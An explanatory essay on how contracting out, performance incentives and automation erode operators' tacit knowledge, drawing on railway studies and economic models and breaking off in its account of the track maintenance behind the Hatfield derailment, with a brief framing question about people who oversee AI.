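# How outsourcing, new incentives and automation erode operators' unwritten expertise, and whether the same happens to people who oversee AI

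## What operators know that is not written down, and how it can be lost

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His examples were everyday ones, such as picking out a familiar face in a crowd, but hazardous work also depends on tacit knowledge. A railway's rule book can specify how often somebody walks a length of track and how wide the gap at a rail joint may be, but it cannot explain what makes an experienced patroller stop and go back for a closer look.

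Operators are the people who run railways, aircraft, hospitals and power stations. Many of their employers have contracted out work that their own staff used to do, many have tied pay or penalties to measured results, and most have handed tasks to machines. Any of these changes can make an organisation lose knowledge that no manual contains. It can also weaken the pride that makes people do a job properly when nobody is looking. There is now the same worry about the programmers, doctors and evaluators who watch, check or correct artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because these systems do more and more of the work on which such people used to learn.

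Losing knowledge and losing safety are separate matters. A railway may lose the workers who were best at detecting faults by ear and still run more safely than before, because it has bought ultrasonic test trains. It may also have a derailment while all its experienced workers are still in their jobs. Each case therefore requires establishing whether knowledge was lost, how it was lost, and whether the loss harmed anyone.

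### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi's word "tacit" covers kinds of knowledge that organisational change affects in very different ways. The sociologist Harry Collins began sorting them out in the 1970s, when he followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found nobody who had built one from published descriptions alone; the successful builders had spent time with someone who already had a working laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge.

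Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. For example, a patroller may know that a certain culvert backs up after two days of rain and softens the ground under the track. He could write that down, but nobody has asked him to, or he assumes that everyone knows. Some people also keep their knowledge to themselves on purpose, according to a summary of Collins on the blog Commoncog. A patroller whose job is about to go out to tender might well do this.

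Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like balancing on a bicycle. A railway patroller uses it when he taps a bolt with a hammer and can tell from the ring and the feel of the handle that the bolt has worked loose. Scientists might in principle describe what he hears and feels, and engineers might build a device to detect it, but a newcomer could not learn the skill by reading the description.

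Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Collins's standard example is the rules of a language. In his bicycle example, balancing is somatic, but riding in traffic also takes a shared sense of what other road users will do. On a railway, collective knowledge includes how worried a patroller has to sound on the telephone before a signaller stops the trains, and whether "wants looking at soon" means this week or tonight. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber's (2013) review of the book, describes how Collins places this knowledge in society rather than in any individual, and treats individuals as parasites on it.

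These three kinds of knowledge are lost in different ways. A retiring patroller can dictate the relational part in his last month, if his employer asks. The hammer skill survives only if somebody has practised beside him. The collective part can be lost even while everyone who shared it is still working, if they no longer work together. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers, calls the relational kind the key to telling the three apart. A manager could sensibly start there too, since some of what looks like craft may simply never have been written down.

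### How a trade passes it on

Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argued in *Situated Learning* (1991) that newcomers learn a trade by doing small but real parts of the work alongside people who know it, and by gradually taking on the most important parts. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, started with hems and buttons on nearly finished clothes and learned last to cut the cloth, where a mistake does the most damage. In some American supermarkets, apprentice butchers had little chance to learn cutting even though experienced cutters worked in the same store, because the apprentices spent their days at a wrapping machine that the room's layout put out of the cutters' sight.

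Operators learn partly from one another's stories. For *Talking about Machines* (1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr followed technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. The company gave them manuals that led from an error code to a repair, but the codes were often misleading, so the technicians also relied on what they told one another about odd machines over meals and coffee. In the best-known episode, a technician and the specialist who had come to help him faced a copier whose error code made no sense. They traded accounts of similar failures until they worked out what was wrong, though much of this work would have looked like chatting on a time sheet.

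Orr's technicians formed an occupational community, a group of people in the same trade who train one another and hold one another to its standards. Pride helps maintain those standards. A patroller may walk the wet end of his section in February partly because the colleague who takes over on Monday would notice if he had not. Breaking up such a group can therefore remove both the training and the mutual checking. But tight-knit trades also pass on shortcuts, and their members can unite against an inspector or a new recruit who asks awkward questions.

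Whole organisations have something comparable called safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that decide how people at work treat hazards, rules and warnings. The term spread after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, when nuclear safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency took it up, and it now appears in accident reports from every transport industry. Many researchers dislike it. Frank Guldenmund's *The Nature of Safety Culture* (2000) reviewed two decades of definitions and questionnaires and found little agreement on what they were measuring. Susan Silbey objected in *Taming Prometheus* (2009) that talk of culture tends to focus on the attitudes of front-line workers and overlook who holds power and money. The term can also lead to circular reasoning, when an investigator infers a bad culture from the accident and then blames the accident on that culture. It is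 useful only when there is evidence of the beliefs and habits from before the accident, such as how many near misses staff reported or how managers treated the last person who held up a train.

### Contracting out

When a railway contracts out its track maintenance, the patrollers and their apprentices may all move to the contractor together, and their knowledge then stays largely intact. They may instead take redundancy or be scattered among several firms that compete for the next contract and have no reason to let their workers mix. The collective knowledge is then probably lost first, and the bodily skill follows as people retire without successors.

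Economists analyse the arrangement as an incomplete contract, which cannot state everything the buyer needs and so leaves some of it to the supplier's good will. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny built the standard model in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), with prisons as their main example. A manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but does damage *b(e)* to quality that the contract fails to cover. He can also put effort *i* into improving quality, worth *β(i)*. The best outcome for society maximises *c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*. A private contractor who controls the facility can cut costs without asking anyone and keep all the savings, but he has to bargain with the government for payment when he improves quality, and gets half the value of the improvement. He therefore maximises *c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*, which leaves out the damage *b(e)*.

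A public employee needs approval for either kind of change, and the government could keep using part of his idea if he left. So he gets only a fraction of the net gain and puts little effort into either.

Some invented figures show how contracting out can do harm or good. Suppose a manager could work out, at a cost to himself of 70, how to run track patrols with half as many experienced people. This would save 100 but cause 60 of damage that the contract doesn't cover. A contractor would go ahead because he would gain 30, though society would lose 30. A public employee who received a quarter of the net gain of 40 would get only 10, less than his cost of 70, so he would not do it. Now suppose a better way of finding cracks would cost 40 to develop and be worth 100. A contractor who could bargain for 50 would develop it, but a public employee who would get only 25 would not. Hart and his colleagues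 concluded that the case against contracting out is strongest where cost-cutting does serious damage that no contract can forbid, and where innovation matters little.

The model does not address know-how specifically, but tacit knowledge is, almost by definition, a part of quality that a contract cannot specify. For example, a client can require a weekly patrol, but not that the patroller stop in the right place and kneel down.

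The usual remedy is for the client to stay an informed customer (regulators often say "intelligent customer"), which means keeping enough expertise to specify contracted work and judge whether it was done well. A client who can recognise a bad repair has less need to trust the contractor's good will. But the people who can judge a repair mostly learned by doing repairs, and after the contract begins nobody on the client's side does any. A client that starts out well informed may therefore be unable to judge the work by the twentieth year, even though nobody decided to give up that expertise.

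It is unclear how much this affects safety in practice. Le Coze and Journé (2024), in *Safe Performance in a World of Global Networks*, distinguish occupational safety, which concerns injuries to workers, from process safety, which concerns control of the dangerous process itself. For occupational safety, an established literature associates subcontracting with worse conditions, especially where small firms at the bottom of a chain cannot afford to turn a job down. For process safety, aircraft makers, nuclear operators and oil companies rely on long chains of contractors and mostly succeed. Some offshore managers say that fully subcontracted activities have an excellent record and that they have nothing to teach the contractor about safety. Some managers in aircraft manufacturing worry that a firm will not speak up if it depends on the client for its next contract. These cases show that contracted-out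 work can be safe, but not how safe the same industries would have been with the work in-house. Le Coze and Journé also concede that researchers know little about how these networks run from day to day.

### Paying for one task among several

New incentives change what people attend to but leave the people and their skills in place, at least at first. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If spending time on one task leaves less for the others, tying pay more strongly to the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. It can then be best to pay a flat wage, even where a good measure exists, or to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Their familiar example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores.

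An imaginary track inspector makes the arithmetic plain. He has 8 hours. He spends *h* of them examining suspicious rails, and the remainder walking, for which the company pays by distance. Each hour of walking is worth *b* to him. The hours on suspicious rails earn nothing, but he cares about finding defects, and the satisfaction he gets is *v√h*; the square root is there because the first hour turns up more than the fourth. He therefore chooses *h* to maximise

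*b(8 − h) + v√h*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives *v/(2√h) = b*, so *h = (v/2b)²*. With *b* = 3 and *v* = 12, he spends 4 hours on suspicious rails and 4 walking. He spends only 1 hour on suspicious rails if the company doubles the rate to *b* = 6, or if the rate stays at 3 and his care halves to *v* = 6.

In either case, his managers would see him walking for 7 hours instead of 4, which their figures would record as an improvement of three-quarters. They could not tell from one shift pattern whether he was responding to the money or had stopped caring. They could find out by putting the rate back to 3, because an inspector who still cares would return to 4 hours, while one whose care has halved would stay at 1.

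In the same calculation, suppose a less skilled inspector finds half as much per unit of attention and takes satisfaction only in what he finds. Halving his skill then also cuts his hours on suspicious rails from 4 to 1, and he finds a quarter of what he used to, so a loss of knowledge could be mistaken for a loss of pride. The example doesn't support scrapping distance pay either, because below a rate of about 2.1 this inspector spends the whole shift on rails that interest him and never walks the others.

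### Whether payment displaces duty

Holmström and Milgrom's effect can occur without any change in people's character. A stronger claim is that payment changes how people see an obligation, so that they stop feeling it. The study usually cited for this is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child. For the first four weeks, research assistants only counted late pick-ups. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of more than ten minutes, on top of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The other four introduced no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

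Late pick-ups in the fined centres averaged 8.0 a week per centre before the fine, 16.4 while it applied and 18.7 in the four weeks after it ended. In the other centres the averages were roughly 10, 9 and 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and said they could not rule out either. In the first, parents had seen a teacher who waited as doing them a kindness they should not abuse. The fine made waiting a service with a price, and parents still saw it that way after the fine was removed. In the second, parents had to guess before the fine what might happen if they were late too often, perhaps losing the child's place, because their contract did not mention lateness. From the small fine, they concluded that the owner was mild and that they had nothing worse to fear, and removing it did not make her seem stricter. Only the first explanation involves duty, and people who cite the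 experiment as proof that money destroys morals tend to leave out the second.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, whom Econlib quoted in 2005, criticised the data, complaining that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) reported a repeat of the study at ten centres over 18 weeks, with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested. Lateness rose again under the fine and rose further once it ended. Delays increased most among the families who had been late most often at the start.

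Fines had the opposite effect in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began charging late parents at its 32 leisure centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first brought parents into a working group. It justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, scaled it to the length of the delay and the family's income, and kept the power to exclude a child. This was a before-and-after count with no comparison group, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the fine. Still, the power to exclude fits Gneezy and Rustichini's information-based explanation rather well, because parents in Asnières had no reason to think that a small payment was the worst that could happen. Larger penalties also deter in the ordinary way. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response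 to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up.

Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, ran eight laboratory experiments that come closer to employment. One player offered a wage and another chose an effort from 1 to 20. In some experiments, the employer could add a fine or a bonus, which could enforce an effort of at most 12, so anything above that had to come from good will. When the fine or bonus was large enough to work, workers gave only the effort it enforced. After the incentives ended, cooperation stayed lower than among players who had never had them. This was mostly because employers who had got used to fines and bonuses offered lower wages, while workers still responded to a given wage with much the same effort. If the same happens in real workplaces, some of what looks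 like a decline in workers' pride is a response to worse treatment by their employers.

The effect is inconsistent across the wider literature. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives* (2024) reported that students collected less for charity when they got a small payment than when they got none, while non-monetary rewards had a better result. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) pooled experiments with 2,894 farmers, fishers and other resource users and found that, on average, payments increased conservation and did not harm it after they stopped. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) gathered 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. After correcting for publication bias, it found that pay had close to zero effect on performance in field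 experiments, which supports neither the view that bonuses help nor the view that they do harm. Those estimates mix school grades, blood donation, games and paid work, none of which is much like patrolling a railway.

Two findings do bear on the inspector. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis of forty years of research, finds that interest in the work itself predicts quality better than incentives do, while incentives are the better predictor of quantity. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* concludes that incentives often succeed, but that people may then do less of some other good thing. Both findings fit Holmström and Milgrom's account of diverted effort better than the idea that incentives erode pride in the work. When standards slip after an organisation introduces a bonus or a penalty, diverted effort is therefore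 the safer first guess, and attributing the decline to lost pride requires separate evidence.

### Automation, and what evidence of each route would look like

Automation can deprive staff of practice even when the staff and their motives stay the same. Deskilling is the loss of skill in a person or a workforce because the work no longer requires or teaches it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that it is worst when the machine handles the routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases. Newcomers are more exposed than veterans, because a signaller with twenty years of manual working may get rusty, but a recruit who has only ever watched a screen never learned the skill.

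If an organisation has lost knowledge by contracting out work, the first signs should be in its staff lists: how many of the people who did the work went to the contractor, how many left the trade, who taught the recruits, and how many people on the client's side have ever done the job. The next sign would be faults that the old staff used to catch and the new staff miss, preferably identified by running the same measuring equipment over the track in both periods. A rise in accidents is weaker evidence than it appears, because serious accidents are rare and reorganisations tend to coincide with new equipment and busier lines. A comparison with a similar railway that kept its own staff through the same years would be better evidence than many interviews with people who regret the change.

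The effect of an incentive should show in how people spend their hours. Paid work should rise and unpaid work fall soon after the scheme starts, most sharply among those with the most to gain. Ending the scheme is then the informative test, as it was for the inspector. If people quickly return to their old habits, they had been responding to the money. If they don't, their sense of duty may have gone, though the parents in Haifa could have behaved as they did because they had learned that the owner was lenient.

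To test whether automation has eroded people's skills, one can switch the machine off and compare their work with their own earlier results and with the work of colleagues who never had it. Poorer unaided work would be evidence of deskilling. If they do as well as ever unaided but let the machine's mistakes through when it is on, the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or lack of an alert without checking, and more practice by hand may not fix it. Recruits who have had the machine since their first day have no earlier results, so they can only be compared with their predecessors at the same stage of training, if those results were recorded.

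## How train drivers and signallers use unwritten knowledge

British train drivers have to know the rules for every line they work, and they also learn how each line feels. *The eyes and ears of the railway* (Fisher and Chung, 2025) examines how drivers use both kinds of knowledge. Over twelve months, the researchers carried out 46 interviews with drivers, driver managers and company directors. One of the researchers also trained on a simulator and watched an experienced manager teach a new driver.

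### Driving by feel

Drivers build up what they call route knowledge from supervised trips and from the notices about irregularities on the line that they read before each shift. After enough trips, much of this knowledge becomes physical. One driver said that someone who drove the same track every day could tell where they were with their eyes shut. Drivers therefore notice an unfamiliar bump, and may report it even if they can only say that the track "felt funny". In autumn, when fallen leaves make the rails slippery, they listen for the clunk of locked wheels and leave more room to brake. They also need to know how each type of train behaves, since a heavy freight train needs different braking from a commuter train.

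In Collins's terms, feeling the bump is somatic knowledge, while knowing that a certain stretch is bad in November is relational knowledge, which drivers pass on by talking. Managers do brief them on the risks of a route, but one driver said that the best information came from colleagues describing how they had just got away with something. He added that drivers were less keen to share their mistakes with management, which means that the people who write the briefings may not hear these lessons.

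Drivers also have to stay alert when nothing unusual is happening. They must keep a foot on a pedal and answer a buzzer within seconds, or the train may stop. These devices check that the driver is awake, but not that he is thinking about the next signal, so drivers have their own methods for staying attentive. Some practise "commentary driving", describing aloud what they are doing. One driver asks himself his speed, his last signal and his next station when he notices his mind has wandered. Another opens the cab door if a radio call interrupts him at a red signal, then shuts it when he returns to driving. Trainees learn such tips from older drivers, who also advise them to go slower when late because they cannot make up the time.

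### Refusing to move

Each train company has a control room, which drivers call "control". Its staff want to keep trains moving because the company may have to pay for delays. Signallers work for Network Rail, the public body that runs the track and signals. When a driver thinks it is unsafe to continue and control disagrees, the driver may have to argue alone, by telephone, while passengers wait.

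One night, platform staff told a driver that a distressed woman was threatening to jump in front of the train if it moved. Control rang every ten minutes to ask whether he could go. He asked whether they wanted to take responsibility if she jumped, stayed where he was and got home at three in the morning. In another case, in London, a train's doors had opened on the wrong side. Control told the driver that everything was sorted out and he had permission to leave. He rang the signaller, who agreed that the train shouldn't go, and they ended the service there.

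A third driver noticed that the signs for a temporary speed restriction were laid out incorrectly. He felt that his manager was not taking the report seriously, so he looked up the industry standard, quoted it and took the matter to the manager above. Other drivers used the rule book in the same way. One would ask control to confirm that it was telling him to break a rule. He said that nine times out of ten the controller made a phone call and came back agreeing with him.

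These drivers could tell from experience that something was wrong, but they often won the argument by quoting a written rule. A controller can easily overrule a driver's feeling about the track, but one who overrules a numbered clause takes the blame if the driver turns out to be right. Drivers also learn from one another which clause to quote and that it is worth ringing the signaller.

It also helps that drivers are not the people under most pressure to avoid delay. When a fault on a train causes a delay, the train company normally pays at least part of the penalty, so a signaller who holds such a train usually costs Network Rail nothing. This is close to Holmström and Milgrom's remedy of giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. But the separation is incomplete, because driver managers download records of each driver's stops and departures and review them with the driver.

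All these stories come from the drivers who won the arguments. Fisher and Chung also interviewed managers and directors, but they list no controllers or signallers, and a controller might remember the night in London differently. Earlier interviewees referred many of the later ones, which may have brought in drivers who were especially committed to the trade. Drivers also have reasons to present themselves as guardians of safety. The role is flattering, and a union can point to it when negotiating over pay or staffing. The drivers' admissions of fault are more convincing because they had less to gain from them. One described stopping a coach's length past the end of a platform after his mind had wandered, and another said he had probably driven in the wrong frame of mind.

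Fisher and Chung also cite official figures that rank Britain's railways first in Europe on a combined measure of deaths and serious injuries. That ranking reflects signalling, train design and level crossings too, so it cannot show how much drivers' judgement contributes. Some of the drivers' claims would be fairly easy to check. Network Rail could compare drivers' reports of rough track with measurements of the same places, and recordings of controllers' phone calls would show how often drivers refused to move and what the fault turned out to be.

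### One trade under many employers

The drivers worked for private companies that ran trains under contract on public track, an arrangement that followed the Railways Act of 1993. Two drivers' accounts suggest that their occupational community survived the change of employer. One told Fisher and Chung that although privatisation had split the drivers into separate companies, they still felt they were "all one". The other described joining a company with a friend who later left for a competitor, and said that drivers who moved on kept in touch.

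One likely reason is that drivers kept doing the same job after privatisation split them among different employers. A driver who changes company still follows the same industry rule book and needs a licence under the same regulator, the Office of Rail and Road. Experienced drivers still teach new ones, and freight drivers learn routes alongside passenger drivers from other firms. The drivers Fisher and Chung studied also work alone in their cabs and keep in touch through networks that span companies, so their community does not depend much on sharing a workplace.

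Drivers' bargaining position probably matters as well. About 96% of them, some 21,000 people, belong to the union ASLEF. Fisher and Chung describe drivers as comparatively well paid and secure, and think this power likely helps them challenge their employers. That seems right, since drivers can more easily leave a train standing if they don't expect to lose their jobs over it. Drivers are also hard to replace quickly, because a newcomer needs training and a licence, and even a qualified driver must learn each new route under supervision. Fisher and Chung did not measure how much this scarcity contributes.

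Their study also cannot separate these explanations, because the drivers have the union, the licence and the shared training all at once. A comparison with a railway that licensed its drivers in the same way but had a weak union would help. The closest evidence they offer is that better pay and conditions went with fewer dangerous driving incidents among truck drivers, but this is only a correlation and comes from a different trade.

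### What signallers know about their area

Signallers also rely on local knowledge, much of it about people they never see. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), Britain's official investigator of railway accidents, examined incidents in which a signaller's decision was almost the only safeguard. Its *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020) drew on 39 earlier investigation reports, observation of seven signallers at four locations, and group interviews with signallers and their managers.

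The clearest example is the private level crossing, where a farmer with a tractor must telephone for permission to cross. The signaller has to work out which crossing the farmer is at, what he is taking across, how long he needs and where the next train is. In June 2015, a signaller in Shropshire thought a tractor driver was calling from a crossing six miles from the real one. He gave permission, and a train passed just after the tractor had cleared the line. In 2018, a driver described a 60.5-tonne articulated lorry as a "wagon".

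A train at 90 mph covers about 40 metres a second. If a tractor needs a minute to cross, the train must be at least 2.4 kilometres away, plus a margin, but the signaller's display may show only that it is somewhere in a 4-kilometre section. Signallers therefore develop what RAIB calls decision points for judging whether someone still has time to cross. They work these out from experience and from watching colleagues, and RAIB found that the points were generally neither standardised nor formally taught.

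Refusing a farmer permission to cross is not always the safe choice, because a farmer who waits too long may cross anyway, especially if he can see a long way down the line. The signaller has to weigh the extra safety margin against the farmer's patience, which he can't judge from a timetable. Signallers face a similar problem when track workers ask for a gap between trains. Holding trains back protects the workers but delays the service, while making the workers wait delays the maintenance. Signallers told RAIB that filling in the forms could take longer than the work itself, and that they might miss a suitable gap while doing so.

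Signallers who watch a crossing by camera are trained to scan the screen in a figure of eight. Some experienced signallers pause at fixed points, because movement is easier to spot than a still figure, and look closely at corners where they know people end up. Others use their knowledge to manage the equipment. For example, they block certain controls so that automatic route setting (software that sets routes from the timetable) cannot send trains along particular routes.

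Pickup, Balfe and colleagues (2013) noted in *'He's not from around here!' The significance of local knowledge* that signallers had long thought local knowledge important, although nobody had defined it precisely. The University of Nottingham's *Local Knowledge in Rail Control* describes a project that looked at infrastructure, trains, geography and how signallers adjust to a system's local shortcomings. According to RAIB, the work by Pickup and colleagues suggested that organisational documents conveyed only about half of this local knowledge.

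When RAIB sorted the causes in the 39 reports, experiential knowledge came up most often, ahead of equipment and workload. The term covers the informal strategies and information that experienced signallers use. RAIB had to add this category because the industry's standard list of ten factors had no separate entry for it, so the ranking depends partly on how RAIB defined it. The reports also cover only incidents, so they cannot show how often this knowledge prevented one. RAIB found many local oddities that experienced signallers knew about and inexperienced ones did not. It also warned that leaving people to develop their own methods makes practice inconsistent and leaves them weak at tasks they rarely do.

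Golightly and Young (2022), in *Local knowledge in rail signalling and balancing trade-offs*, added knowledge about the public at crossings to an earlier list of what signallers need to know. They stressed how signallers combine the different parts of that knowledge when they have to balance delay against safety. RAIB paid for the research, and Golightly had done the fieldwork for RAIB's investigation, so the paper and the investigation should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

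RAIB recommended that Network Rail find out what experienced signallers know and teach it to the rest, and Network Rail commissioned two research projects in response. Stewart (2025), writing for the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reported that it had closed the recommendation after Network Rail showed that it had added the findings to its procedure for selecting and training signallers. Network Rail had also worked with a supplier on a simulator that becomes more complex as training progresses. This suggests that, with effort, an employer can write down at least some of what looks like unwritten skill, or have trainees practise it. The regulator's decision confirms that the training changed, but not that new signallers now make better decisions.

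### "We are trackmen"

Pride in the work can be a hazard too. In *We are trackmen*, Ferreira recalls a night observing a British maintenance crew as they removed the steel clips that hold a rail in place. Their company had supplied a levering tool for the job, but the men preferred a sledgehammer because it was faster and, as he puts it, more "manly". The worker aimed to knock each clip out with one blow so that it flew into the steel sole of his own boot and did not hit anyone else. If it missed the boot, it could hit his legs.

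The crew called themselves trackmen. Ferreira understood the phrase "we are trackmen" as pride in looking after one another and a piece of the railway they thought of as theirs. Track workers were being killed, and a project manager at the company blamed a poor safety culture. He thought "we are trackmen" had to go. Ferreira writes that the project, like many similar ones, changed nothing meaningful.

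Ferreira clearly disliked the project, and we have only his account of the manager's argument. Still, the manager had a point. The sledgehammer technique was skilled, quick and a source of pride, but it sent pieces of steel towards people's legs. Ferreira also says that a main cause of death and serious injury was working beside, or having to cross, tracks that were still open to trains, a danger that crews could still face every night after giving up their names and sledgehammers.

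A later accident gives some support to both men. In 2019, a train struck and killed two track workers at Margam in Wales. RAIB's *Summary of Learning 10. Management Assurance* (2024) records that some of the planning and working practices there were unsafe and broke the required procedures, and that the company's own checks had become more of a "tick box" exercise and had missed this. The unsafe practices support the manager's worry about what crews do among themselves, but managers had not been looking closely enough to notice them.

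After Margam, the industry's safety body, RSSB, studied how companies could learn how track workers really do their jobs. RSSB's *Helping organisations understand what track workers really do* recommends engaging with the workforce and describes several ways to do it. These methods depend on workers being willing to tell a manager about their shortcuts, and a campaign against the name they are proud of would probably make them less willing.

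## British track maintenance under contract and the Hatfield derailment

Until 1994, a single state-owned company, British Rail, ran Britain's trains and maintained the track. Its chairman was responsible for the safety of the whole railway, and all its departments could consult the same research centre in Derby. John Major's Conservative government then split the company into more than a hundred parts and sold them. It wanted more competition than earlier governments had created when they sold gas, water and telephones as whole monopolies.

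Railtrack, a new company, took over the track and signals in 1994 and employed the signallers. The government floated it on the stock exchange in 1996. Twenty-five train companies ran the passenger services with trains rented from three leasing companies. The people who maintained the track worked for six outside contractors, which had bought British Rail's seven maintenance units.

Railtrack therefore owned a railway that it could not repair itself. *Nostalgia for Nationalisation*, by the sociologist Tim Strangleman (2002), says that the government's advisers deliberately kept engineering out of the company because they thought the dull work of mending track would put investors off. Ministers assumed that skilled workers would move to the new firms and take their expertise with them.

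### The first maintenance contracts

The first contracts, known as RT1A, divided the network into 35 areas. Railtrack signed them in September 1995, after most of the staff had left British Rail. In 2004, Iain Coucher told the journalist Richard Hope what happened next. Coucher was then deputy chief executive of Network Rail, which had replaced Railtrack in 2002. He was taking maintenance back in-house, so he had a reason to stress the contracts' faults.

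Each contractor received a lump sum, regardless of how many people it sent out. Railtrack assumed that private firms could do the work for 30% less than before, so it wrote contracts under which the sum fell over time. To protect its profit, a firm had to cut its own costs at least as fast, and most of the possible savings were in labour. Coucher said that the firms' combined workforce fell from about 18,000 to about 12,000 by 1999, and that they were nevertheless losing money by 1997 or 1998. They later had to hire again, but he said that maintenance had lost a great deal of experience by then.

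Strangleman cites a different count, by the writer Ian Jack, in which the number of full-time track workers fell from 30,000 under British Rail to between 15,000 and 19,000 after privatisation. The two counts must include different groups of people, but both show a fall of at least a third. Neither shows which workers left, and experienced patrollers would have taken much more knowledge with them than the same number of clerks and labourers.

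Contractors also subcontracted much of the work. Railtrack had about a dozen prime contractors for track maintenance and renewal. They used about 2,000 subcontractors, according to The Irish Times' *Railtrack fails to outsource its business*. Railtrack's first chairman, Sir Robert Horton, had come from the oil industry, where companies commonly used contractors to run rigs and maintain refineries.

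British Rail's maintenance systems and most of its engineering records went to the contractors too. Railtrack kept few engineers because it expected the contractors to make most decisions and check their own work. It specified results, such as how many minutes of delay the track caused, and left the methods to the contractors. But a rail with a growing crack causes no delay until somebody slows the trains or the rail breaks, so the delay figures could look good while the track was getting worse.

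The contracts also left a gap between routine maintenance and renewal. British Rail had a third category between the two, heavy repairs that extended the life of old track, which Coucher said privatisation "sort of missed off". When a stretch of track wore out, the contractor would say that it was too old to maintain and that Railtrack should pay to renew it. Railtrack would reply that the contractor could still maintain it and that the lump sum already covered the work. Each had a financial reason for its position, and Railtrack did not know what condition the track was in. Strangleman describes a similar boundary, by which a repair to more than a certain length of rail counted as a renewal and became another company's job.

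In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model of an incomplete contract, only the contractor gains by letting quality slip. Under Railtrack's contracts, Railtrack, as the buyer, also had an incentive to let quality slip, since it could save money by insisting that worn-out track was still maintainable.

Railtrack tried to regain control through new forms of contract in 1999 and 2000. By then the contractors had five years of cost records, and they raised their prices. In many areas Railtrack abandoned the lump sum, agreed to pay whatever the work cost plus a margin, and took on the risk of delay penalties. Coucher said that the railway's performance declined in the summer of 2000 because the contractors no longer had any incentive to get out and maintain the track. If he was right, Railtrack had replaced contracts that encouraged contractors to cut staff with ones that gave them no reason to work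 quickly.

### What a delay cost

Railtrack had to pay when it could not give train companies the track access it had promised. Maintenance firms paid if their work overran its allotted time, and the Rail Regulator could penalise companies that failed to provide the timetabled service. Closing a line to change a rail, or slowing trains until someone could change it, therefore cost money immediately, while leaving the rail in place cost nothing unless it broke.

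Some invented figures show how such payments affect a decision. Suppose that a speed limit over a cracked rail delays each of 150 trains a day by two minutes, and that Railtrack pays £50 for each minute. The limit then costs £15,000 a day, or £2.7 million over six months. If a derailment would cost the company £100 million, the limit is worth imposing on financial grounds alone only if the rail has more than a 2.7% chance of derailing a train in that time. If the regulator doubles the payments, the chance has to exceed 5.4%. Coucher said that the regulator did double them around 1999 or 2000.

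The answer then depends on who estimates the chance. An engineer who has seen hundreds of cracked rails may be able to say whether it is nearer to 1% or 10% for this one. A manager who has never examined a cracked rail knows how much the speed limit will cost him in delay payments, but he can't estimate the risk. Delay payments are therefore most dangerous in a company that has lost its engineers.

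The payments also did some good, because they gave the company a financial reason to prevent broken rails and temporary speed limits, which cause delays. Coucher's account of the summer of 2000 depends on this incentive. It works best for faults that cause frequent, small delays, because managers see the cost of neglecting them within weeks, but they get no such warning before a rare catastrophic failure.

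### The rail at Welham Green

The rail that broke was the outer rail of a curve at Welham Green, just south of Hatfield, on the main line from London to Leeds and Edinburgh. In *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, a case study for an engineering safety programme, the engineer Roger Kemp explains how such rails fail. Every passing wheel presses on the rail, and also drags along its surface when the train accelerates, brakes or goes round a curve. After enough wheels have passed, fine cracks open in the surface. Engineers call this rolling contact fatigue, or gauge corner cracking when it appears on the upper inside edge of the rail.

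A crack of this kind speeds up as it gets deeper. When a new rail cools, the outside hardens first. The core then shrinks as it cools, which compresses the outer layer and leaves the core under tension. The compression slows a crack while it is in the outer layer. Once the crack reaches the core, the tension there makes it change direction and grow much faster, until the rail breaks right through. Someone who had watched a crack grow slowly for months might therefore overestimate how much time was left.

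Tom Winsor, the Rail Regulator, described the early cracks as hairline fractures that the naked eye may miss. Later, pieces of steel flake off and leave the surface pitted.

Railtrack had several warnings before the crash. At the later trial, the prosecution said that the faulty rail had been identified 21 months beforehand, which would have been January 1999. Bradley's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* puts the discovery at 11 months before. The two accounts may refer to different inspections, but even on the later date Railtrack had most of a year's notice. In late 1999, a cracked rail in Durham alarmed the company's engineers, and a letter that December warned that Railtrack's own track specification was not enough to guard against this type of fatigue.

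The engineers then reviewed the whole of the East Coast Main Line. The North Mymms History Project's *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023), which draws on a book by Adrian Gray, describes what happened next. Early in 2000, the engineers listed the places most at risk and put the curves at Hatfield and Welham Green among the highest priorities. They planned to replace the Welham Green rail in May, then decided it was urgent and brought the work forward to April. New rail reached the site on 28 April.

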